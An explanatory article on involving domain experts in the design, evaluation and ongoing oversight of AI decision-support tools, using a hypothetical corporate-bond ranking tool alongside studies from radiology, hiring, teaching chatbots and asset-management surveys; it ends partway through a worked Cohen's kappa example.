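# Involving domain experts in the design and ongoing oversight of AI decision-support tools

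## What does it mean to involve practitioners in an AI decision-support tool?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a forecast, ranking, summary or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Doctors use such tools when they read scans, and credit officers use them when they judge loan applications. Portfolio managers, who choose what an investment fund buys and sells, use them because they have more securities to follow than they can read about. These professionals are responsible for the outcome, but someone else usually built the software. Involving them means having them help design the software and oversee it after launch.

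Involving practitioners in an AI decision-support tool can mean anything from interviewing them for half an hour to giving them a veto over the launch. The usual argument for involving them is that they know the work. But there is a good deal of evidence that experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas and that people who oversee a machine miss its errors. Practitioners also have bonuses and careers to protect when a new tool is introduced.

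### Who makes the decision

Decision support differs from automation in who makes the final decision. If a portfolio manager sees a model's ranking of shares and chooses what to buy, the model is supporting the decision, but if the same ranking goes straight to an order system, the decision is automated. Tal Schwartz, whose company sells a fund that an AI agent manages alone, makes the same distinction in The Daily Upside's *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, saying that in most of what the industry calls AI-powered investing, "The AI suggests and a human decides."

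It can be hard to tell whether a tool supports a decision or makes it. AI Clarity, a new hedge fund product, holds 80 to 100 large American companies for about three years each. According to The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, which cites Bloomberg, AI agents pick the shares and decide when to buy and sell, while one of the founders and his team set limits and approve the trades. Whether the team controls the decisions depends on whether it has the time and information to refuse. The fund would replace about thirty holdings a year, which leaves room to examine each proposal, but the same sign-off over thousands of trades a day would be a formality. An assessment should therefore look for overrides, which are practitioners' decisions to depart from what the tool recommends. If overriding is impossible in practice, the tool makes the decision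 even when a person formally approves it.

Investment firms mostly use AI to support decisions rather than make them. The consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers (firms that invest other people's money) in February 2026. According to its report, *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026), 55% had integrated AI into at least one investment process, 27% were piloting it and 18% had not integrated it. While 68% used it to supply insight and analysis, only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. Fewer firms use AI for tasks closer to the trade itself. Asianet Newsable's *Just 8% of fund managers see better returns from AI* gives the survey's figures by task: 49% of firms had integrated AI into research, 40% into data processing, 13% into portfolio construction and 7% into trade execution. *82% of South African Investment Managers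 Use AI* shows a larger gap in that country, where 90% of the firms that reported their uses named research and 2% named trading.

These accounts come from the firms themselves, which have an interest in looking modern. In *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI*, the fund rater Morningstar looked for meaningful AI integration across roughly 3,200 strategies and found it in fewer than 20 firms. Only 8% of the firms in Mercer's survey reported measurably better returns from AI.

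S&P Global, which spoke with market participants during the year, reports that people use AI most to summarise research, review documents, find information and follow market developments. Even regular users check its output against established data sources. Analysts and portfolio managers make the decisions themselves because they consider human judgement essential for understanding context and questioning assumptions. Hedgeweek reports in *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* that Citadel, a large hedge fund firm, encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but discourages them from letting it form investment theses by itself. Citadel, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Bridgewater all refuse to let AI decide trades alone, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial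 Times reporting.

The spread of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, has not yet moved this line far. In October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, two British financial regulators, published a survey of the sector. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute, and that 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact steps such as executing trades, even counting planned deployments.

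### A tool that ranks bonds

Suppose an asset manager runs a fund of corporate bonds, which are tradable loans to companies. A corporate bond normally pays more than a government bond. The difference, called the spread, compensates the holder for the risk that the company will not repay and the difficulty of selling the bond quickly. The fund may buy any of two thousand bonds, but its portfolio manager can follow perhaps two hundred closely, so the firm acquires a tool. Every morning the tool ranks all two thousand by forecast risk-adjusted return over the next six months and adds a few sentences explaining each ranking. For example, the spread may be wide for a company with this credit rating, and the company's debt may have fallen for three consecutive quarters. The manager reads the list and decides what to trade.

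A practitioner, or domain expert, is a person who does the work that the tool supports. Here that means chiefly the portfolio manager, but also the credit analysts who study the companies and the traders who find someone to take the other side of a deal. Each of these groups knows things that the others do not. The developers, who build or adapt the tool, may be the firm's own data scientists and engineers or an outside vendor. An independent risk function monitors or validates the tool and does not report to the business that profits from it. The clients, such as pension savers, bear the losses but never see the ranking. These roles can overlap. A quantitative researcher who writes the model and also trades on it is both practitioner and developer, which leaves the firm with one fewer person who can look at the model from outside.

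### From first idea to retirement

Practitioners can contribute before any software exists, when the firm chooses which problem to solve. Its executives may want a tool that finds bonds to buy, while the manager may already have plenty of candidates and prefer early warning about holdings that are going bad. A practitioner can say which decision needs help, if any.

The next step is choosing the data and the target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Six-month return, a seemingly obvious target, can be hard to measure because many corporate bonds go days without trading, and the price in a database may be an estimate at which nobody could have sold. A trader can tell the developers which prices to trust. An analyst may argue for a different target, such as default or a cut in the credit rating. Once building starts, practitioners can try early versions and point out problems.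 For example, an explanation might mention how much debt a company has but leave out that half of it falls due next year.

Testing requires a standard for what counts as a good answer. Practitioners can help write the evaluation rubric, the written criteria people use to grade the tool's outputs, and can supply hard cases from memory. The firm may then try shadow running, in which it operates the tool on live cases without letting the output affect decisions, then compares the tool's ranking with what the manager did and what the bonds returned. At launch, somebody has to decide whether to use the tool, who may use it and within what limits. The manager might accept it for the bonds of financially strong companies but refuse it for those of companies close to default, where there are few past cases to learn from.

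In daily use, the manager and analysts see more of the tool's output than anyone else. They can record each override with a reason and report explanations that look wrong. They may also notice drift, which is a change in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes, that makes the tool less reliable than when the firm tested it. A sharp rise in interest rates could cause drift in a model trained on data from a decade of low rates. The list may also change when developers retrain the tool on newer data or a vendor replaces the language model that writes the explanations. Practitioners can then rerun the cases they care about and say whether the new behaviour is acceptable. When the firm retires the tool, they are the ones who know whether the team can still do the work without it.

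Projects do not follow this order strictly. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, point out that training results routinely send developers back to earlier stages. They also criticize most participatory efforts for being brief or covering a single phase. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that participation typically starts after others have set the objectives and constraints, and rarely includes rights after launch, such as audits or a way to contest results. Under that pattern, the manager in the bond example would comment on the screen only after the target was fixed, and would not be told when the model changed.

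*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) includes only AI projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work. Across its 131 participatory projects, participation was most common in formulating the problem, evaluation and governance, and less common in developing or training the model. The collection therefore shows where people take part when participation is real, but provides little evidence of how common that is, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point.

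When a firm buys a ready-made tool, its practitioners miss the early stages of design. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* reports that 63% of asset managers use vendors' off-the-shelf AI tools, while 28% have models developed internally. If the bond tool comes from a vendor, another company has already chosen the problem, the data and the target, with or without practitioners' help. The firm's practitioners can still help adapt the tool, and 51% of managers use vendor tools with some customisation of their own. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, think that participation can achieve the most at this layer, where a team adapts a general model to a particular field, because no workplace can afford to train the general model itself. As for the late stages, Lewis Silkin, a law firm, notes that British financial firms widely reported human approval and review before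 deployment, but that monitoring and periodic review afterwards were much less common.

### How much say

Practitioners can have a lot of influence or almost none at any of these stages. In the lightest form of involvement, developers interview the manager, or show the manager a prototype and note the reaction. Labelling data is nearly as light. An analyst who marks five hundred past bonds as sound or risky may shape the model's behaviour more than anyone else, but has no say over what the labels are for. In shared design, practitioners and developers work out the target, the explanations and the tests together, and either side can propose something the other had not considered. In the strongest form, the tool cannot launch without practitioners' approval, and they can order changes to it or stop it.

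In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) drew on nine traditions, ranging from user-centred design to democratic theory, to build a similar scale that runs from consulting people to letting them own the project. One especially useful question they attach to it is what is on the table. Asking the manager to choose among three screen layouts may take as long as asking what the tool ought to rank, but only the second conversation can change what the tool is. When they applied the scale to 80 research papers that called their own approach participatory AI, they found that most of the projects consulted people on particular details without letting them make the key design decisions. Their interviews with 12 of the researchers suggest that this was because time and money ran short, and teams fell back on human or algorithmic stand-ins for the participants.

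In Mushkani's collection, participation requires at least that people have some way to influence decisions, so user testing alone does not qualify. The same minimum suits the bond tool. If a manager tried the screen for an afternoon but their comments could not have changed anything, they were a test subject and not a participant.

A description of a practitioner's involvement has to give the stage as well as the degree, because someone can have a veto at launch but no say in the target. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) does this with a RACI matrix, a management chart that records who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for it, who the team must consult, and who it only needs to inform. Assessors then check at each stage whether each person's actual role matches the chart. A matrix for the bond tool would show that the manager is accountable for every trade, but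 that the vendor at most informs the manager when the model changes.

### Two arguments from the trade unions

How much say practitioners need depends on why they are being involved. In participatory design, a technology's future users share in the design decisions rather than only offering opinions. Elmqvist and colleagues trace the approach to projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions began together in the late 1970s. Automation of routine factory and office work was already familiar by then, but the unions worried because it had begun to reach jobs that required training or craftsmanship, including nursing. Computers might replace workers in these jobs or make their work less skilled.

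The projects were based on the claims that workers had a democratic right to shape the tools that were changing their work, and that designers needed to learn from workers' expertise. Workers also had to learn what the technology could do before they could make sensible requests. Researchers in the movement wanted people to think of a computer as a resource under a skilled worker's control, whereas the prevailing view was that technology is a system that shapes and constrains what people do. In the early 1980s, critics of artificial intelligence were making a related case against expert systems, which were programs meant to capture a specialist's knowledge. They argued that human expertise would be hard to capture.

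The two claims call for different kinds of involvement. If practitioners matter because of what they know, involving them is worthwhile only where it improves the tool, and good interviews may be enough. If they matter because they have a right to a say, interviewing them is not enough, even if it makes the tool more accurate. Delgado and colleagues call these the instrumental and normative motives, and observe that a project can have both.

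The argument from rights fits a trading floor less well than a factory, because the unions spoke for people with little control over their machines, whereas a successful portfolio manager may outrank the whole data science team. The twenty participants in the Montréal workshops behind *Co-Producing AI* also held that decision rights should lie with the communities that bear a system's consequences. The scheme that came out of those workshops includes a community veto, but it is a proposal that nobody there had tried on a working tool. Applied to the bond tool, its principle gives the strongest claim to the clients whose savings are at stake and leaves the manager only a say over working conditions. The case for involving practitioners in investment therefore rests mostly on the argument from knowledge, which holds only if they know something useful that the data and the developers lack.

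## What do practitioners know that data and developers miss?

Practitioners may know what a tool should predict, how its data were produced, which errors do the most harm, and facts about a particular case that are missing from its inputs. Developers can learn some of this, and a data scientist with ten years at a bond fund will already know much of it. A developer who has only a table of past prices will probably miss it, because little of it shows in the table.

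### What the tool should predict

A model can accurately predict the target its developers chose and still make the decision worse. Suppose the bond tool forecasts that a bond will gain 60 basis points (0.6%) over the next six months, and the desk wants to buy $10 million of it. Dealers charge more for the bond than they will pay for it, and such a large order moves the price against the fund, so buying the bond and later selling it costs 80 basis points. Even if the forecast is exactly right, the fund gains $60,000 on the bond but spends $80,000 on trading, for a net loss of $20,000.

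The tool's accuracy record would not reveal the problem, because the forecast counts as a success. A trader would have asked for a target that subtracts the cost of trading in the size the desk needs, which would change the ranking. A second bond with a forecast gain of 35 basis points and trading costs of 10 would rank below the first before costs but well above it after costs. Such mistakes do not cancel out over many trades. Bonds that are hard to sell usually pay more to compensate, so a tool that ranks by return before costs will tend to put the bonds that are most expensive to trade near the top.

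A trader knows from trying larger orders that dealers will honour their quoted prices for a particular bond on an order of $500,000 but not on one of $10 million. Any competent developer knows that trading costs money, but is less likely to know about this limit.

Practitioners might also have asked for a different tool. VU Amsterdam's *Practical tips for AI development*, which draws on four years of research inside organisations, describes a complex algorithm that matched candidates to jobs. It failed because it did not fit the way recruiters worked, but a simpler tool, which pointed out candidates the recruiters had overlooked, succeeded.

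### How the data came about

People who work with the process that produces a number often know when the number is misleading. For example, pricing services estimate the prices of rarely traded bonds from those of similar bonds, and the estimates may take several days to reflect bad news. The database then shows a small fall each day for several days. A model trained on these prices will learn that falls follow falls, and its forecasts of the recorded price will be good but useless for trading. A developer might take the pattern for a strong signal, while a trader who has tried to sell at such prices would suspect the estimates.

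Labels can mislead in the same way. To train and test many models, developers need past cases with the right answer attached, which they call the ground truth. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) points out that outside AI, the phrase means information that objective evidence has shown to be true. In AI, it means the data that the algorithm learns from, which may be somebody's opinion.

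In an earlier study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), the same three researchers spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, following 23 managers as they evaluated five AI tools. The managers were doctors, and most still read scans. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an x-ray of the hand, another outlined brain tumours, a third sorted chest x-rays by urgency, and two looked for breast cancer. All five had high published scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, the bone-age tool scored 0.989 and the mammogram tool scored 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists. When the hospital tried the tools on its own cases, none met expectations. One manager called the tumour outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp.

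To find an explanation, the managers began to ask what the labels stood for. The bone-age labels were the average opinion of three radiologists, and no further test could show whether that opinion was right. In the mammogram study, the readers had worked without the patients' earlier images to make the comparison with the software fair, but radiologists regard skipping those images as malpractice. The breast ultrasound tool used two cropped pictures and left out clinical facts that the doctors considered very important. A high score could therefore mean that a tool had matched or beaten experts who were doing only part of their usual job. Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between know-what, the conclusions that a label records, and know-how, the habits of checking and comparing that radiologists use to reach a conclusion they can act on.

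The radiologists knew a good deal about what was wrong with the labels, but their own diagnoses were not a reliable standard, so the trials did not show that the radiologists were right and the tools wrong. Most of the labels in the trials were the opinions of the hospital's own radiologists, and when the managers examined these, they found that the radiologists disagreed about where a tumour ends. One manager admitted to having no idea how good the experts were. The hospital took three of the tools further anyway, partly because its existing ways of measuring tumours and bone age were so unreliable.

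For *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman spent two years observing developers build a machine-learning system for hiring at another organisation, a large international one. The developers originally aimed to get the experts "out the loop" and let the algorithm find the truth in the data. Instead, they went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and ended with a practice that combined machine learning with that knowledge. The researchers attribute this to mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made both developers and experts think about how they produced their knowledge.

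*Hiring Algorithms* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, appears to describe the same project. The company had more than 10,000 applicants a year for 100 trainee jobs, and its vendor promised to remove subjectivity and bias. Applicants played computer games that measured their traits, and an algorithm scored them by how closely they resembled the company's top performers. Someone still had to decide who the top performers were, which is one reason it was hard to leave people out. The company chose 40 employees by their appraisal scores. Appraisals are usually managers' opinions, so the tool may have learned from the same kind of judgement it was meant to replace. People who work at a company can say whether its appraisals reward good work or getting on with the boss. This case helps explain why developers came to need experts, but it is not evidence that the combined practice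 chose better trainees.

### Facts about a single case

Most prediction tools use a fixed list of inputs. *The Value of Context* (2024) argues that more circumstances might matter than any such list can include. In the paper's mathematical model, the human evaluator also has the advantage of choosing what to ask next based on what they have already learned, while the algorithm uses the same inputs for everyone.

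*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, gives an example based on a real case. A student told an adviser that a medical condition made it impossible to walk long distances. The algorithm had no input for the condition, but the adviser and student worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student went on to get high grades.

In the bond fund, the tool might rank a company's bonds highly because its debts are low and its profits steady. A credit analyst hears that a private equity firm has bought the company, so they reread the bond's contract. They find a clause that lets the new owner move the company's most valuable brand into a subsidiary the bondholders have no claim on. None of the tool's inputs has changed, but the bondholders would now recover much less if the company failed.

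### Which errors cost most

A model trained to be right as often as possible treats all errors alike. Suppose a $100 bond earns $2 more than a government bond if the company survives and loses $60 if it defaults. Buying it breaks even when the chance of default is 2 in 62, or about 3%. The model would predict default only when the chance was above 50%, so it would call nearly every bond safe. A developer who knew both amounts could correct this. But a fund manager may also know that a default would frighten clients into withdrawing their money, which would force the fund to sell other bonds at a bad time.

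The radiology managers could accept false alarms from the tool that moved urgent chest x-rays to the front of the queue, as long as it missed no urgent case. For their trial, they also relabelled an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal, which changed how many x-rays the tool would move forward.

### The evidence that formulas beat experts

The main objection to relying on practitioners' knowledge is that experts often predict less accurately than simple formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared clinical prediction, in which an expert mentally weighs information about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines that information. In most of the roughly 20 comparative studies available by then, the formulas did as well as the experts or better.

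Later research mostly supports this. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quote a 1996 preface in which Meehl cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which found the clinicians more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners and found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate across 67 studies. The gap is smaller still in medical studies that compared doctors with statistical models at predicting patient outcomes. The models had a median score of 0.73, on the same scale as the radiology tools, and the doctors 0.71, though nearly all of these studies had a high risk of bias.

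When a formula and an expert perform equally well, the formula is still the better choice because it is cheaper and always gives the same answer to the same facts. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts who make high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence. They say experts should sometimes replace their own judgement with a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out.

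Meehl allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would set the formula's prediction aside. Broken legs are rare, so past data may contain no example of one, but the effect is obvious. The clause in the bond contract is close to this kind of exception.

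But people see broken legs too often. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 70 right, and one of its 30 errors is due to a real broken leg. An analyst spots it and reverses that forecast, but also reverses ten others because of a bad feeling about the management or an odd remark from a supplier. If these ten are no different from the rest, the formula was right about seven of them. The analyst has corrected four forecasts and spoiled seven, so the total falls from 70 to 67. Overriding a forecast helps, on average, only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right about it.

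Many professionals don't meet that standard. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who received an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made override decisions that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges evidently can recognise a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, but a judge's confidence or seniority is poor evidence of that ability.

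### Choosing the variables and weighing them

An expert can be less accurate than a formula and still know something the formula lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes this point about experts who observe a fact missing from the algorithm's data. Suppose the bond tool gives two companies a 5% chance of default each, while an analyst gives them 20% and 40%. The true figures are 2% and 8%. The analyst greatly overestimates both risks and is less accurate than the tool on each, but correctly sees that the second company is riskier. A model that took the analyst's estimates as an input could use the difference between them and correct for the overestimation. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the better question is often whether people's judgement can improve the best algorithm an organisation is able to use, rather than whether people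 beat an algorithm on average.

The research that began with Meehl mostly counts against experts' ability to weigh variables, which is a different skill from knowing which variables matter. People are good at collecting information and worse at combining it. In one early study, a formula clearly beat a hospital's psychiatric staff at predicting how patients would respond to shock therapy. The formula's inputs were rather vague impressions of the patients, of the kind that psychiatrists form in their daily work. The clinicians' observations were useful, but the formula combined them better than the staff did. Even Bishop and Trout grant that discovering a good formula takes some expertise.

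These contests also start after someone has decided what to predict and how to score it. In the trading example, a formula could beat every trader at forecasting the bond's return before costs and still lose the fund money once costs are included.

This suggests a division of work. Practitioners should have a large say in choosing the target, checking where the data came from, proposing inputs and judging how serious each kind of error is. Developers should usually estimate each input's weight from the data. If the analyst keeps finding the same dangerous clause in bond contracts, the developers should turn it into an input, so that the model can estimate how much it matters. That leaves overrides for facts too rare for their effect to be estimated from past cases, and the analyst should be able to say what the fact is.

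Experts can be wrong about the variables too. When the company in *Hiring Algorithms* tested its old selection process, it found that its assessors tended to prefer extroverted candidates, although its top performers were less extroverted than the average employee. It concluded that the assessors were biased. The evidence was thin because it came from 40 people chosen by their appraisal scores, but it shows why developers should check practitioners' suggestions against data before building them into a tool.

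### What language models can read

The radiology and hiring tools worked from images and game scores. A language model can also read the bond's contract, the analysts' old notes and the textbooks that explain why estimated prices mislead, so analysts are no longer the only ones who can find the dangerous clause. The limit that *The Value of Context* places on algorithms does not apply to a system that searches for documents and decides what to look up next, because its inputs vary from case to case. A developer who asks a language model what can go wrong when forecasting bond returns will probably learn about trading costs too.

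Some knowledge is missing from the data because nobody has written it down. A trader may know which dealer would take $10 million of a bond this afternoon because she spoke to four of them in the morning. An analyst may remember that the firm stopped using a data supplier because its figures were often late. Firms could record much of this. The radiologists' know-how is harder to capture because it includes skills that people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. A model might still learn part of such a skill from enough examples of good work, but it would depend on the labels, with all the problems the hospital found.

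What practitioners can add to a forecast therefore depends on what the tool already has, and a firm should check again when the tool gains new inputs. It could take pairs of bonds that the tool rates equally using every available document, ask the analyst which bond in each pair will do better, and check the answers against the results. If the analyst does no better than chance over many pairs, *Auditing for Human Expertise* suggests automating the forecast or at least giving people less freedom to override it. The firm would still need someone to notice that a desk can't profit from a correct forecast of 60 basis points if it pays 80 to trade.

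## How are practitioners brought into the design?

Practitioners' knowledge helps a tool only if developers hear it while they can still act on it. A trader who explains trading costs before developers choose the model's target can change what the model learns, but after launch the explanation comes too late to affect that choice. Developers use a fairly standard set of methods to get this knowledge early. They watch practitioners work, agree with them on a problem and a target, go through the data, show prototypes, write an evaluation rubric, test the tool on realistic tasks and run it in shadow mode. Few projects use all of these methods.

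### Watching the work

People leave out a lot when they describe their own jobs, so it helps to begin by watching them work. In the bond fund, a developer might sit with the portfolio manager and a trader for a week and write down what each of them looks at, whom they call and when they give up on an idea. The manager may have asked for help finding bonds to buy, but the developer may see them buy four bonds without difficulty, then spend two afternoons deciding what to sell because a client had withdrawn money.

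Balyasny Asset Management, a hedge fund firm with about 180 investment teams, let staff from OpenAI, its model supplier, watch analysts use its research tool. OpenAI's *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026), a customer story and therefore partly an advertisement, credits this with faster improvements. The 20-person team that built the tool also included domain experts. The merger arbitrage teams, which bet on whether announced takeovers will go through, pointed out that the tool had to revise its estimate of a deal's chances whenever a new filing or press release appeared. The developers extended it to do so.

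Observers see only the people who agree to be observed, and only during the week they visit. A quiet week shows little about what a bond desk does when prices are falling. The number of people involved is often tiny, too. *User-Centered Methods in Explainable AI Development for Hospital Clinical Decision Support* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed published accounts of 11 hospital tools. Only four of the projects had involved users before designing the tool, and two of those four had involved just two people each. In one of these pairs, both were senior clinicians, although earlier research had found that senior and junior doctors use decision support differently. A portfolio manager with twenty years' experience and an analyst with two could easily differ in the same way.

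### Agreeing on the problem

Once the developers have watched the practitioners work, the two groups and whoever is paying for the tool should be able to write a page stating which decision it will help with, what it will predict and which errors would be serious. The answers depend a good deal on who is making the decision. The Dutch bank ING built two tools for the bond market. Their users trade the same bonds with each other but needed different predictions.

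ING's credit trading team in London and its data analysts developed Katana for the bank's own traders (ING, 2017). Clients ask these traders for a price on a particular bond, usually in competition with other banks, and Katana predicts the price at which the client will trade. ING then worked with PGGM, a Dutch pension investor, on a version for investors. Investors rarely need the prediction the first tool makes, because their task is to pick bonds rather than answer requests for prices. A list of 2,000 bonds contains about two million possible pairs in which an investor could sell one and buy the other. According to Markets Media, the second tool, Katana Lens, searches for bonds whose yield or spread looks unusual against the past six to twelve months for similar risks.

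These discussions often start too late, after someone has already decided to build a model. Delgado and colleagues found that only 8 of the 80 participatory projects they studied involved people to shape the system's scope and purpose. None let participants conclude that AI was the wrong solution. This is partly due to how the researchers chose their sample, since a project that dropped AI would not have produced a paper about designing it. But their interviewees also reported that often only the manner of deployment was open to discussion. A bond manager who thinks the fund needs a better supplier of prices rather than a model should have a chance to say so before the firm hires data scientists.

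### Going through the data

Practitioners can say which records to distrust, and they can also name data that developers wouldn't think to ask for. In Lee's *ING moves into provision of technology to the buy side*, Santiago Braje, then ING's head of credit trading, says traders would find it useful to see recent prices, the quotes with which ING had failed to win a trade, and how far those quotes were from the winning price. Suppose a client wants to buy a bond, ING offers it at 100.30 and a competitor wins at 100.25. The lost quote shows that 100.30 was too high that day, but it would be missing if a model were trained only on ING's completed trades.

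For the bond tool, the developers might take fifty records at random and the fifty on which an early model did worst, then go through them with a trader and a credit analyst. The useful results are notes on each field (where the number comes from, how old it may be, when to ignore it) and a list of records to exclude. The developers may also ask the analyst to label cases. Labelling is dull and soon takes more hours than practitioners have, so developers look for substitutes.

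### Prototypes

Showing people a rough version of a tool brings out objections they would not have thought of in an interview. Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021), in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, did this for a tool to help family doctors and other primary-care staff choose antidepressants. They held 30-minute sessions with ten clinicians and later worked with eight, including four from the first round. The first-round sessions were split equally between discussing how the clinicians already chose drugs and reviewing simple mock-ups for an invented patient. The mock-ups showed the chance that the patient would give up treatment, the reasons for that prediction and a list of suitable drugs.

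The researchers had set out to help clinicians choose a drug, but the clinicians wanted a tool they could also show to patients, because they and their patients make that choice together. They also did not want to judge whether to trust the model each time it made a prediction, which would use up much of a short appointment. The researchers concluded that the tool should offer an explanation on request, comparing its recommendation with the standard guidelines. None of this required a trained model, so changing the design took very little work.

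People mostly comment on what they are shown, which is a weakness of the method. All 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants influence the screen design, but only 8 let them influence the model itself, for example its inputs or the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Developers can address this by making prototypes that differ in what the model calculates. The bond manager could compare a ranking before trading costs, a ranking after them and a list of current holdings that are getting riskier, all in the same plain table.

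Practitioners can now make the prototype themselves. About half of the some 700 employees at Norway's sovereign wealth fund write their own AI tools with Anthropic's Claude, mostly to gather information for decisions, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). Norges Bank (2026), which manages the fund, puts the share who write code at more than half. Analysts who build their own tools don't need a workshop to tell a developer what is wrong with them. But a tool made for one person's own use has usually been tested only by that person, and colleagues may start relying on it before anyone has checked its data. At Balyasny, a central team supplies the components, evaluates the models and sets the compliance limits, and the investment teams build their own agents from those components.

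### A rubric for a teaching chatbot

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a project turns experts' knowledge into a rubric. It describes 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 with a team at a university building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, attended its daily meetings and read its messages. The team had three developers, and the experts came from the university's teaching centre, where they advise lecturers in private consultations.

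The developers wanted examples of good consultations, both to train the model and to judge its answers. They had hoped to record real ones but gave up the idea because recording might have discouraged lecturers or made them less frank. They then staged some conversations with four participants, but the transcripts were full of fillers and short replies and took too long to clean. So they built a program that simulated a lecturer with a problem while an expert typed the advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour and working at their own pace, produced more than 130 dialogues this way.

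That was enough for evaluation but not for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on the experts' ones. The team did not have time to evaluate these directly and looked only at what the chatbot produced after training. Synthetic dialogues outnumbered those involving experts by seven or eight to one, and any bad advice in them could have passed into the model unnoticed.

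The developers first drafted the rubric's criteria from best-practice advice they found online. The result was generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, then compared some of the chatbot's answers with the scores of an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria), and finally tried the chatbot themselves. This was a lot to take in, and one expert needed time to work out that the judge was grading the chatbot while the experts were supposed to be assessing the criteria. Another would have liked to read the criteria beforehand. The experts couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores, so they made small changes to the wording and didn't change the structure.

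The team next asked experts to grade the chatbot's answers. Each expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score with a reason. This was so tedious that the developers took over the grading. After the workshops, they were confident that they knew roughly how the experts would apply the rubric. They also adjusted the AI judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones, though changing the prompt could still shift its scores. Fatigue had already been a problem with the simulator. One expert could manage two or three conversations at a sitting before the lecturer's problems began to repeat.

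Each of these decisions made sense for a small team with a deadline. Together they moved much of the judgement about what counts as good advice from the consultants to three developers and a language model. The team could still truthfully say it had built the chatbot with experts. The study followed a single team and ended before launch, so it can't show whether these decisions made the chatbot worse.

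The developers also suspected that a criterion was unimportant if nearly every answer got full marks on it, and they tried another that might separate their chatbot from a standard model. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it is a poor way to check whether one is safe. In the bond tool, answers might get full marks on "every figure matches the source document" for a year, but that criterion could become the most important one when the vendor changes the model.

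Much of this would also apply to an investment firm. Portfolio managers' time is expensive, which adds to the pressure to replace it with a developer's or a machine's. Client meetings and investment committees are private too. A developer who has spent three afternoons with credit analysts will probably feel able to grade on their behalf. The bond tool's rankings can at least be checked against how the bonds performed six months later, whereas it is hard to tell whether advice on teaching was any good. Bond performance can't be used to check the written explanations, which still need a reader who knows what a credit analyst would object to.

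OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, another customer story, describes how financial advisers and prompt engineers (staff who write the model's instructions) grade the model's summaries for accuracy and coherence. The team uses the grades to improve its prompts. The bank also reran sample questions every day to find weaknesses. A firm can keep experts' grades useful this way without asking them to regrade everything, as long as someone adds new questions as the work changes.

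### Whether two analysts agree

Before a firm lets an AI judge grade in place of its analysts, it should check whether the analysts agree with each other. Suppose two credit analysts separately grade the same 100 explanations from the bond tool. They both accept 60 and both reject 20, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They therefore agree on 80 of the 100.

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Each analyst accepts 70 explanations in total. Two people who accepted 70% at random would both accept an explanation 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both reject it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

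kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

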